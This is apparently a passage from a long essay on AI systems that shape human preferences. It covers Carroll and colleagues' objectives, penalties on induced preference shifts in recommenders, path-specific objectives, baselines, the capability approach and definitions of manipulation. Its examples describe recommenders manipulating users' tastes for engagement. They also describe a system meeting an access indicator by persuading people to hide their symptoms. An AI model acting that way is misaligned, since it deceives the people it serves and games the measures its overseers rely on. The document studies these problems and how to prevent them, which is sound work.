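Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | do nothing) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

Suppose a listener, Maya, likes pop. Left alone, she has a 70 per cent chance of still preferring pop next year and a 30 per cent chance of preferring folk. As a pop fan, she would give a folk song 2 points, and as a folk fan she would give it 10, so a folk song next year scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4. She would give a pop song 8 points as a pop fan and 4 as a folk fan, so it scores 6.8. The system could turn Maya into a folk fan who gives every folk song 10, but it would still get only 4.4 for each.

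Unlike a system that always follows Maya's starting preferences, this one allows for changes she would have made herself. But it can go wrong because the person may no longer have the preferences it follows. It pushes the reluctant poet into a life he hates because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, "doing nothing" means showing ordinary news, which would not have lost the reader's trust. The objective therefore scores every headline by the tastes of a reader who still trusts the feed, and the policy that scores highest is to show clickbait throughout.

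### Forbidding influence

A stricter designer could require the system to leave people's preferences on their natural course. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective keeps the real-time objective, in which the person judges each step by the preferences she has at that step, but allows only policies that satisfy

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | do nothing).

This rule protects both the poet and the newspaper reader, but it also rules out most of what people use AI systems for. Since θ includes a person's beliefs, a tutor breaks the rule by teaching, and an assistant breaks it by mentioning a relevant fact. An assistant could still book a train if the journey didn't change how its user evaluated anything. In most of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only policy that satisfies the rule.

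An obvious fix is to allow a little influence. Kanwal and Tran's bounded influence constraint limits the total divergence from the reference policy over the whole period to a budget B, and the shift in any single step to δ_max. The step limit prevents a system from using its whole budget at once. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation.

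However, limiting how much a system influences each person doesn't limit its effect on a group's decision. If the town would have voted 52 to 48 for B, the system needs to move only three residents to get A, and they may be so close to undecided that a tiny nudge is enough. A designer who cares about the vote would need a separate limit on how far the system may move the total, and in a close vote that limit would have to be almost zero.

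### Giving every preference state a veto

The most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, ParetoUD, permits influence when nobody could object to it, including any version of the person that the system could bring about. Write EU_θ(π) for the total score that policy π can expect if θ does all the scoring. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every reachable θ.

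The system must then choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better according to one θ without being worse according to another. The idea behind the test comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no participant would do better by walking away.

Suppose Maya's music app can either leave her to find her own songs or spend the year introducing her to folk, which would convert her. Her total scores for the year are:

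| Who does the scoring | Do nothing | Introduce folk |
|---|---|---|
| Maya as a pop fan | 10 | 8 |
| Maya as a folk fan | 2 | 50 |

ParetoUD forbids the introduction because the pop fan would lose 2 points. The folk fan would gain 48, but that can't outweigh the loss because the rule never adds up scores from different preference states. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide whether the two Mayas use the same scale. But a loss in any one state is enough to rule out a policy, and doing nothing is the only policy that is certain not to be ruled out.

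The number of vetoes also grows with the system's power. A preference state is reachable if any policy could produce it, including policies the system would never use. If an assistant is persuasive enough to turn a user into a fanatical opponent of vaccines, that possible version of her can veto a reminder about a vaccination. If a town applied the rule to each of its 100 residents separately, with two reachable states each, a new clinic would have to be acceptable under all 200 preference states.

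The rule does allow some actions. In an example from the paper's appendix, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor undecided, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But the rule also lets the system choose which one, which is a lot of influence over someone's life for a cautious rule to allow.

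ParetoUD can also miss harm that comes from the change in preferences itself. In another appendix example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to two by frightening him into aiming for three. With his original aims, he would score drinking one unit at −1 and drinking two at 0. Once frightened, he scores drinking two at −5, mostly because of his new anxiety. ParetoUD permits this because the original man and the frightened man each compare drinking one unit with drinking two at their own fixed level of anxiety, so neither comparison includes the harm of becoming anxious.

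Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit only inaction. They suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good actions, its designers might ask whether to build it at all. That seems right for a persuasive recommender but rather strict for a language tutor.

### Penalising shifts in a recommender

To apply any of these rules, a designer has to predict how people's preferences would develop with and without the system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to do this using only the information a real platform has, which is what it showed users and what they picked.

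They first trained a model on past records to predict each user's next choice. The model had to estimate the user's current tastes and base its prediction on that estimate, so it also learned how tastes tend to change. They could then use it to predict where users' tastes would end up under a recommender that nobody had deployed yet.

The study's ideal baseline was a hypothetical group of users who could see all content and choose freely among it. No such users exist, so the study substituted a recommender that picks items at random. This recommender has no strategy, but using it isn't the same as having no recommender, and users' tastes drifted under it too.

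The system's score for each item combined three ratings with equal weight:

uₜ·xₜ + u₀·xₜ + uₜʳⁿᵈ·xₜ.

Here xₜ is the item the user picks and uₜ is her tastes at that moment, so the first term is ordinary engagement. The second term measures how well the item fits her starting tastes u₀, and the third how well it fits the tastes she would have had with random recommendations. A system that changes her tastes gains on the first term but may lose on the other two.

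Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real user's true tastes. All the users started with similar tastes, and the designers made users with certain other tastes more predictable and so easier to please. They compared short-sighted recommenders with ones trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. These are average totals over 1,000 simulated users, calculated from the users' true tastes:

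| Recommender | Engagement | Rated by starting tastes | Rated by random-feed tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender pushed users' tastes towards a single point. It got the most engagement, but judged by users' initial tastes, the items they chose had a total value of roughly zero. Adding the penalty kept users much closer to both baselines but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might consider it substantial.

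We would expect a system to do well on the two ratings it was trained to improve. It is more useful to know that the method still worked when the researchers had only the learned model for training and evaluation. A penalised long-term recommender trained that way had a true sum of 15.52, against 3.36 for an unpenalised one. The learned model estimated these sums at 15.15 and 7.17. An auditor relying on those estimates would have picked the better recommender but thought the worse one about twice as good as it was.

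The researchers designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from manipulating users, and they assumed a known rule linking tastes to choices. Real users' tastes also change because of their beliefs about the world, not just what appears in their feeds. The experiment shows that the penalty can work if the model of users is roughly right, but it doesn't estimate how much real platforms change users' tastes.

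### Cutting the path through preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) aims to remove a system's incentive to change preferences, though the system could still change them without one. It divides the world into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones, such as a user's political views. Delicate variables are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. The system may observe them, but it is not rewarded for effects that pass through them.

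Suppose the system is considering action a, and write ā for some default action. Its score is

U(a, Z_ā),

the result of taking a while the delicate variable Z behaves as it would have under ā. In their toy example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push him into the river. An ordinary system pushes him and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the robot evaluates each plan as if the person would stay where he is. Pushing him then opens no short cut, so it goes the long way.

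If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way after all. Farquhar and colleagues think we often want this responsiveness, and we may want it in a recommender, since users develop new interests for their own reasons. But it also means that a system that would never make anyone fond of gambling could freely cater to people whom a rival app had made fond of it.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran a recommender simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which people become more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommender to try to influence their loyalty to the platform. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in interests without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of recommendations, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. The drift didn't stop, because even random recommendations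 changed these users. If a user's favourite articles would radicalise her, any accurate recommender puts her at risk, whether or not it has an incentive to change her.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say safety also requires stability, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from many directions, but accept that proving stability looks hard. Beyond a single step, experiments alone also can't determine the score, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. For example, nobody can observe a person who has watched a month of recommended videos and still has the tastes of someone who hasn't.

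According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it is trying to achieve. This method cuts the path from people's preferences to the system's score, which removes the intention to change those preferences in this sense. A company could then truthfully say that its system did not intend to change the views of the 20 residents in the town who changed their minds.

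### Measuring the baseline

Uninfluenced preferences are easier to estimate for an aggregator than for a system that serves individuals. Nobody can observe Maya both with and without her music app, but a majority vote needs only totals, and researchers can use a sample to estimate what a population would have wanted without the app.

The easiest method is to survey people about their preferences once, before they use the system. But the answers go out of date, and they can't cover a policy that nobody had proposed at the time. A company that has run chatbots for years can survey its users before each new model, but those users have already been exposed to its older models. Children who grow up with AI systems will have no record of their preferences from before they were exposed.

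A randomised held-out group solves the ageing problem, because its members live through the same events as everyone else. Suppose a city keeps 1,000 randomly chosen residents off its AI assistant for a year. At the end, 58 per cent of users favour policy A, compared with 45 per cent of the held-out group. The city can estimate uninfluenced support at 45 per cent, give or take about 3 points for sampling error, and conclude that A would have lost. Some held-out residents will use the assistant anyway. The rest have to do without it, which is a minor loss if it recommends films but a serious one if it helps people get medical care.

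The assistant can also influence held-out residents indirectly, through their conversations with users. Suppose these conversations shift held-out residents half as much as the assistant shifts users. The true figure without the assistant would then be 32 per cent, with users having moved 26 points to 58 and the held-out group 13 points to 45. The city would estimate the assistant's influence at 13 points, half its real size. If both groups moved equally, the comparison would show no influence, even though the assistant's total influence would be greatest in that case.

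Keeping whole towns off the system reduces this leakage, but it requires many towns, and national news still reaches them. The remaining option is to compare populations that already differ in whether they use the system. Suppose support for A rises from 40 to 58 per cent in a region with the assistant, and from 42 to 50 per cent in a region without it. If support in both regions would otherwise have risen by the same 8 points, the assistant accounts for 10 of the 18 points in the first region, and uninfluenced support there is 48 per cent. This method costs little and keeps nobody off the system on purpose. But a region may lack the assistant because its government distrusts foreign technology, in which case its politics would probably have changed differently from the other region's anyway. Once nearly everyone uses such systems, the people who still refuse them are likely to be unusual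 in other ways.

Could people simply take a break? *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user with an innate opinion x₀ whose feed keeps showing her content with opinion u₀. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀,

where η depends on how strongly her innate opinion holds her. Someone firmly against a proposal (−1) whose feed is firmly for it (+1) ends up at +0.2 if η is 0.4. If she gradually cuts down her use, she drifts back to −1. A long enough break would then reveal what she would have thought without the feed.

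However, the model assumes that a person's innate opinion persists while the system influences them, and someone who has learned something or formed a habit may no longer have that opinion to return to. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models similar users in a social network, where friends influence them as well, so a user who takes a break from the app can still be influenced by friends who are using it.

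### Whether any baseline is neutral

Even if an AI system is switched off, schools, advertisements, newspapers and other companies' systems go on shaping what people want. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content face the same difficulty, and according to Carroll and colleagues, these researchers disagree about the right baseline. Perhaps the most common choice is a feed in reverse chronological order, but some have used a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. A chronological feed still favours whoever posts most often, and people without the platform might watch television, which would also influence them.

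The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about how a recommender has influenced a user. Suppose political videos make up 30 per cent of what she watches with the recommender, but would make up 20 per cent on a chronological feed and 35 per cent if she watched television instead. The recommender has increased her political viewing relative to the feed but reduced it relative to television.

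In the town, doing nothing may mean keeping one of the policies. If A is already in force and would stay so without the system, the twenty movable residents favour A in the baseline, and A wins 60 to 40. If B had come first, B would win. Following uninfluenced preferences would then keep whichever policy the town already had.

Having several AI systems creates a further problem. Suppose two assistants both recommend A, and either one alone would persuade the twenty residents. If one were switched off, the other would still persuade them, so by the do-nothing test neither had any influence. The residents' support then counts in full for both assistants, although it wouldn't exist if both were off. The town could use a baseline with both assistants off, but each company would then be held partly responsible for its competitor's behaviour.

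Without a neutral baseline, the method can't be said to uncover people's own true preferences, but this is less of a problem for holding a system responsible for its own influence on them. Inspectors can measure what a factory adds to a river that farms have already polluted, as long as they state where they took the comparison sample. A town could likewise fix several baselines in advance, so that the company can't pick a favorable one later. If B wins under all of them, the lack of a neutral baseline hardly matters, but if the winner changes, uninfluenced preferences don't settle the question.

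### Preferences that deprivation had already shaped

Sen's point about deprivation applies here too, because preferences that no AI system has influenced may still have adapted to poverty. Suppose the AI system that divides the 10 units of medical funding between North and South also answers residents' questions. It truthfully tells South's residents what a clinic could do for them, and they raise their request from 2 units to 8, the same as North's. Counting the new request would give each village 5 units, but a system that follows uninfluenced preferences would ignore the increase and give South 2 again.

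Meanwhile the rule counts North's 8 in full, although years of living with a clinic helped produce that request. It excludes one recent influence, which in this case was accurate information, and keeps the effects of every older one.

A defender can reply that the baseline limits the system's power without endorsing anyone's preferences. When a judge steps down from a case because she has money at stake, that doesn't show that her replacement is wise. Farquhar and colleagues likewise remove the system's incentive to change people's political views without deciding which views are good. They note that there may be no defensible ranking of such views, or that building one into a machine may be unethical.

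The reply works well for training. Developers can refuse to reward the system for any rise or fall in South's request, so it has no reason to raise or suppress demand, while South's residents remain free to ask for 8. The reply works less well for dividing the money, because the system has to use some figure for South, and using the old one determines who gets medical care.

The strict rule excludes only changes the system itself caused. If a visiting nurse had given South's residents the same facts, their request for 8 units would count. The source of the information matters, odd as that seems, because the nurse doesn't divide the budget and has no score that improves when villages become easier to satisfy. A town could get the same protection by having one system inform people and an independent body count their requests. If South has neither a nurse nor an independent body, the rule leaves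 it with 2 units until someone else tells its residents what they are missing.

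## The case for a standard outside preferences

A doctor could find out that South needs a clinic without asking residents whether they want one. She could count untreated infections or measure how far sick children have to travel for care. If an AI system divided the money based on figures like these, it would gain nothing by persuading residents to ask for less, and they wouldn't get less money because they asked for little.

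Sen and Nussbaum proposed judging policies partly by people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (Sen 2005) distinguishes these opportunities from what people do with them. When Gandhi fasted in protest at British rule, he was as badly nourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten. Income is also an imperfect guide to capability, because a disabled person may be able to do much less than her neighbour with the same income.

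### Nussbaum's list and threshold

Nussbaum thought this idea gave governments too little guidance unless someone named the capabilities that matter most. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, objected that some freedoms are trivial, some are harmful and some limit others, so a government can't simply promote freedom. She proposed ten central capabilities as requirements of a life with dignity:

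- Life: living to a normal age.
- Bodily health: including adequate food and shelter.
- Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safe from assault, with choice about sex and reproduction.
- Senses, imagination and thought: using them in a way that an adequate education makes possible.
- Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger without constant fear.
- Practical reason: forming an idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to live.
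- Affiliation: living with other people, with self-respect and without discrimination.
- Other species: living with concern for animals and nature.
- Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
- Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and having equal rights to property and work.

A society that leaves any citizen below an appropriate threshold on any of these is not fully just, however rich it is. Each society can work out in more detail what the items require. The threshold applies to every person separately, so a husband's good health can't make up for his wife's poor health. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum says her theory deliberately avoids a complete account of what makes life valuable, so that people with different religions and philosophies can accept it.

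A legal right alone doesn't meet the threshold. Nussbaum says that women in many countries are legally allowed to take part in politics but face threats of violence if they leave the house. She told the Singaporean policy journal ETHOS, in *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), that a capability combines "internal formation with external possibility". A woman can therefore lack the capability to vote because someone is blocking the polling station, or because nobody taught her how elections work.

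Preferences still have a supporting role. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum treated people's informed desires as a check on the list of capabilities, and as a source of the public support that any constitution needs in order to survive. She thought that people who have gained these capabilities seldom want to give them up. People tend to value whatever they are used to, so a refusal to give up schooling is more telling if it comes from people who were once content without it. Nussbaum (2014) also expected capabilities to shape preferences, by encouraging hope and preventing pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming.

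### How a fixed standard breaks the circle

Suppose each village needs 4 units of funding to keep its residents above a minimum level of health. The AI system gives each village 4 units and divides the remaining 2 in proportion to their requests. North asks for 8 and South for 2, so they receive 5.6 and 4.4.

If each village then asks for what it received last time, the next division is 5.12 and 4.88, then about 5.02 and 4.98, and the shares keep approaching 5 and 5. Only the equal division is self-confirming with these floors, whereas every division was when the system divided the whole budget by requests.

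If the designer had set the floors at 4 for North and 2 for South, the same process would have ended at about 6.7 and 3.3. When people adapt completely, their original requests have no lasting effect and the floors determine the long-run result. A mistake in the floors would therefore be as permanent as the original unfairness was.

A standard outside preferences can also break the tie in case one of the town, where 60 of the 100 residents come to favour whichever policy is in force. Suppose the residents also report the same satisfaction under both policies, but inspectors find these differences:

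| | Under policy A | Under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who favour the policy | 60 | 60 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Residents who can get medical care | 92 | 78 |
| Residents who can get a secondary education | 88 | 81 |
| Residents who can take part in town decisions | 90 | 73 |

The first two rows give no reason to choose either policy. The other three all favour A, so nobody has to decide how much schooling is worth compared with health. If G(x) stands for these three figures under policy x, the town can compare G(A) with G(B) directly, whereas the earlier rule had to start from P(x), people's preferences under x. Persuading more residents to love B would not change the comparison between G(A) and G(B).

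Preferences could still decide a great deal. If two policies did equally well for health, schooling and political voice, the town could vote on which one it liked better.

### Sen's objection to a fixed list

Sen also named capabilities he thought important, including being well nourished, moving about, getting an education and taking part in public life. But in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) objected to theorists fixing a single list in advance for every purpose, which he compared to building a "mausoleum". A list for measuring poverty may not suit an assessment of human rights, and people's understanding of what matters can improve. Even with an agreed list, someone has to decide how much each item counts. Sen wanted public reasoning to settle both the list and the weights.

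The two positions are closer than they sound here, because Nussbaum called her list tentative and open to revision. They differ most when a majority wants to leave something out. If most people in a country think women should stay out of politics, Nussbaum can say that women there lack a basic entitlement. On Sen's approach, that depends more on how the public argument goes. He thought public reasoning has to be impartial and should include criticism from outside the country, so a simple vote wouldn't be enough.

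Sen also thought that capabilities don't account for whether a process is fair. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men, so a planner who cared only about equal opportunities for a long life could give men more medical attention. Sen thought this would be unfair to women even if it made lifespans more equal. In another of his examples, Natasha wants to go out for the evening, and the authorities force her to. She does what she would have chosen anyway, but they have still violated her freedom.

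An AI system might manipulate a town into building a clinic. The residents' opportunities for medical care would improve, and the health figures would not show the manipulation. A capability standard therefore needs separate rules about how a system may meet it.

### Where the circle returns

Suppose the town drops B and considers policy C, under which 95 residents can get medical care and 96 can get a secondary education, but only 73 can take part in town decisions. A is better for political voice and C is better for medical care and education, so the town has to weigh these against each other. It does this through a public discussion, and an AI system writes the summaries that residents read.

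While A is in force, many residents go to meetings and come to value them, so they weight health, schooling and political voice equally. While C is in force, fewer people go, and the system's summaries concentrate on health and schooling. Residents then weight health at 0.5, schooling at 0.3 and political voice at 0.2.

| Weights | Score of A | Score of C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, as residents prefer under A | 90.0 | 88.0 |
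| 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as residents prefer under C | 90.4 | 90.9 |

Each policy ranks first under the weights that people adopt while living under it. The town is in the same situation as in case one, except that the policy now changes the standards people use to judge it.

The system has less room to influence the result than before. It could not make B beat A by changing the weights, because B is worse on all three measures. A floor would limit the system further. If the town had required in advance that at least 80 residents be able to take part in decisions, C would fail under any weights. Nussbaum's threshold covers every resident, so even A falls short of it. But a discussion that can change the weights can also lower the floor. The town could prevent this by writing the floor into its constitution, though a bad floor would then be harder to correct, which was Sen's worry.

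A system may also satisfy an indicator without providing the capability. Suppose 30 residents a day want to see a doctor and the clinic can see 20. The town measures access by the share of appointment requests met the same day, which is 67 per cent. The system could raise this to 100 per cent by hiring another doctor or, more cheaply, by persuading ten people a day that their symptoms aren't worth mentioning. The indicator gives the system an incentive to change what people want, even though it doesn't count preferences.

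Independent medical examinations would expose that trick, because persuasion doesn't cure an infection. But they measure health itself, so someone like Gandhi would count as deprived, and a system that tried to maximise measured health might pressure people into available treatment they had good reasons to refuse. Measures of access have a different flaw, since they can reward a system for suppressing demand. Inspectors can catch more of both problems by using both kinds of measure and collecting the figures themselves.

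### Paternalism and mistaken diagnoses

Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by leaving people free to decline what governments guarantee. Sen similarly argues that immigrants should be free to keep their ancestral customs but should not be expected to.

This reply works best when an opportunity costs little. If South were a community of monks who wanted to repair their monastery, a clinic they never used would still use money they had asked to spend on repairs. Nussbaum also conceded in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that the list contains a contestable idea of choice, since it emphasises critical reasoning that many people don't practise. A woman who lives by obedience to her church might reject that idea as well as some of the opportunities.

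The philosopher Serene Khader tried to make officials more careful about whose preferences they question. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she counts a person's preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with their basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and would probably change if they scrutinised it and lived in better conditions. Khader doesn't think such people have lost the ability to run their own lives. For example, a woman who eats less than her sons may be making a reasonable bargain for their support in her old age.

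Khader's remedy is deliberation, in which an aid worker who suspects adaptation finds out why the person wants what she wants and then works with her on what to change. The aid worker may find that the preference reflects a sensible trade-off, an obstacle such as a missing bus, or a harmless cultural difference.

An AI system could hold this conversation with far more people than aid workers can reach, but it could also steer their answers. Khader's third condition is especially vulnerable to steering because it concerns whether the person would change her mind. A persuasive enough system could talk almost anyone out of almost any preference and then report that the preference had been adaptive.

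Elizabeth Barnes argues that people have made this kind of mistake about disability. Many disabled people say they are content to be disabled, and others dismiss this as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes replies that these critics assume what they need to prove. They suspect adaptation because they already believe disability makes people worse off, and the testimony they dismiss is evidence against that belief. People could have used similar reasoning to dismiss gay people's contentment in a society that regarded being gay as a misfortune.

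This is a strong objection to discounting what people say merely because they lack something on a list, but not to building ramps. Town officials can recognize that a woman in a wheelchair can't get into the town hall, and fix this, without telling her that she is wrong to be content with her life.

Even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many people. Suppose 1,000 residents say they are happy without some item on the list, and 200 of them have adapted in Khader's sense. If a system classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly, it will flag 160 residents who have adapted and 160 who haven't, so half of the people it overrules will have no adaptive preference.

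### Norms for a system's role

Some AI researchers want systems to follow standards other than preferences, though they don't generally start from Nussbaum's list. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that each system should follow norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant would try to meet the ideal of a good assistant.

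On this account, a good assistant stays uncertain about what its user wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting applies in another. If the user faces a hard choice between two careers, it gives her information and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it refuses to help her harm other people. Developers could train such an assistant on people's judgements of how well its answers meet these standards.

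Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already use something like a standard outside preferences. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. For example, most raters might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories and still think that it shouldn't write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto in that case. For judgements about harm, developers could choose raters from the groups most directly affected.

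This approach would protect Bob better than counting his approval. The norm against manipulating users would stay the same after the recommender had converted him, so his later enthusiasm couldn't excuse the manipulation. But the paper also says that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its norms, and AI assistants may influence the negotiators. Where people can't agree, the paper suggests using norms they would hypothetically agree to. An assistant can't persuade hypothetical negotiators, but someone has to predict what they would say, and the prediction may be wrong or self-serving.

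### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the companies, markets and governments that use AI. A platform treats a user who wants meaningful connection as a "daily active user", and investors then treat her as a source of quarterly revenue. Each step loses information about what she cared about. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record why people want something and how it relates to their other values. A ranking of preferences alone can't distinguish someone who scrolls out of compulsion from someone keeping up with friends.

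Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a difficult case, such as deciding how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to cite the Bible but came to focus on whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser to follow in that situation, and the system uses these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest.

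In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that the interviews revealed values people already had. The language model asked the questions that led from the Bible to the mentors, so it may have changed people's views. Edelman and colleagues themselves list the difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question.

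Edelman and colleagues also propose AI intermediaries that would bargain on behalf of many consumers and pay suppliers by results. A gym would earn money when its members stayed fit and energetic, and an AI company would earn money when its assistant made users' lives go better. Both can now profit from subscriptions that people regret. However, the intermediaries would measure flourishing by customers' own values, so a supplier could earn more by getting customers to expect less of life. Edelman and colleagues recognise that the measure has to resist manipulation. They describe work on thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

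### A theory of value for wants that AI has shaped

The closest application of the capability argument to AI is Ruan's (2026) *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, which considers a possible economy where AI systems can do much of the valuable mental work. Ruan argues that a system can become very good at satisfying wants "it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", so purchases and engagement don't show by themselves that people are better off. The more a system influences what people want, the more its evaluators need evidence that doesn't depend on those wants.

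Ruan would value a system by the lasting difference it makes to people's capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible alternative. Evaluators would report separate results for physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and environmental well-being. They could combine these results into one score for a particular decision if they disclosed the weights. However, no score could justify falling below minimum standards, which cover basic health and security, freedom from manipulation, protection of minorities from severe harm, and environmental limits.

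In the paper's worked example, two firms install identical AI systems. Both firms halve the human hours needed per unit of output and increase their profits. One firm quickly dismisses workers and monitors those who remain. The other introduces the system in stages, insures wages, shortens working time and gives workers a say in redesigning their jobs. The firms have similar productivity figures, but the second does better on Ruan's separate results.

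Like the comparison between A and B, this is an easy case, because the second firm treats people better on every listed measure. A harder test would be a gradual transition that protected current workers but raised prices for poor customers. Ruan accepts that weights and floors require democratic and other public justification, so a system that influences public debate could also influence the weights and floors. The theory also requires agreement on spiritual well-being and even "collective expansion of consciousness", which go well beyond Nussbaum's minimum. Ruan leaves formulas and empirical calibration for later work.

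All three AI proposals also prohibit manipulation, but none gives inspectors a test for detecting it. If an assistant persuades a South resident to ask for a clinic, its makers can say it educated the resident when critics accuse it of manipulation, and the health figures won't settle the dispute.

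## How to tell manipulation from legitimate change

Suppose a resident of South changes her request to a clinic after a month of conversations with an AI assistant. Her village may well need one, but the assistant could still have changed her mind in an unacceptable way. If the change was legitimate, her new request should count as much as her old one would have. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which changes are legitimate.

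Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI may change people's values, compares two people who start out bored by jazz and end up loving it. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Most people would object to Elsa's change but not to Daniel's. Since both now have the same taste, the objection must be to how she acquired it.

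Threats and accidental head injuries can also change what someone wants, but manipulation is usually harder to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments and leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. A lot of influence fits neither description well, including the influence of most music, advertising and friendship.

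### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their main argument is that people who know about an influence can take it into account. If a manager offers her staff overtime pay, they can weigh the money against their evenings. Even if she threatens to fire them, they know why they are giving in. If they don't notice an influence, they can't weigh it or know that they are giving in to it.

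The same authors compare two groups of friends. One group openly tempts someone who shouldn't drink by parading martinis in front of her. The other knows she wants to drink less and secretly arranges for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. The authors think only the second group manipulates her, even though she makes the decision she thinks she should.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, uses a stricter idea of hiddenness to explain what is wrong with the fox's indifference to the grapes. Colburn calls an influence covert if the person it affects is necessarily unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he recognised that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. A pupil may not know that her tutor chose problems about football to win her over, but this influence isn't covert, because she could find out and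 still love mathematics.

The purpose of an influence may matter more than the technique. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may serve her interests if the agent has detected a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to make her comply with an insurer's rules. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) adds that she has not consented to the objective and has no reason to suspect it. On these definitions, explaining how a chatbot works doesn't clear a company of manipulation if the company doesn't disclose what the chatbot is for.

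The test fails when someone exploits a weakness openly. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic to start drinking again, so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and his co-authors reply that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she acted for a bad reason. That keeps their definition consistent, but it doesn't help someone decide which preferences to count. If an app openly tempted a recovering gambler until he preferred betting to everything else, few people would give that preference full weight just because the app had been open.

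The test can also be too broad. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that many ordinary systems may already count as covert, because most people don't understand how their recommender works. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence that it does.

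### Bypassed or corrupted deliberation

The philosopher Robert Noggle faulted manipulation for what it does to someone's mind. In his account, beliefs should ideally be true, desires should be for things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator moves one of these away from its ideal, for example by lying to someone, tempting her or making her angrier than the facts justify. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

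This explains why the employee wrongs his colleague even though he hides nothing from her. It also covers true statements that mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about several recent crashes. Every fact may be correct, but you will probably end up more afraid of flying than the risk warrants.

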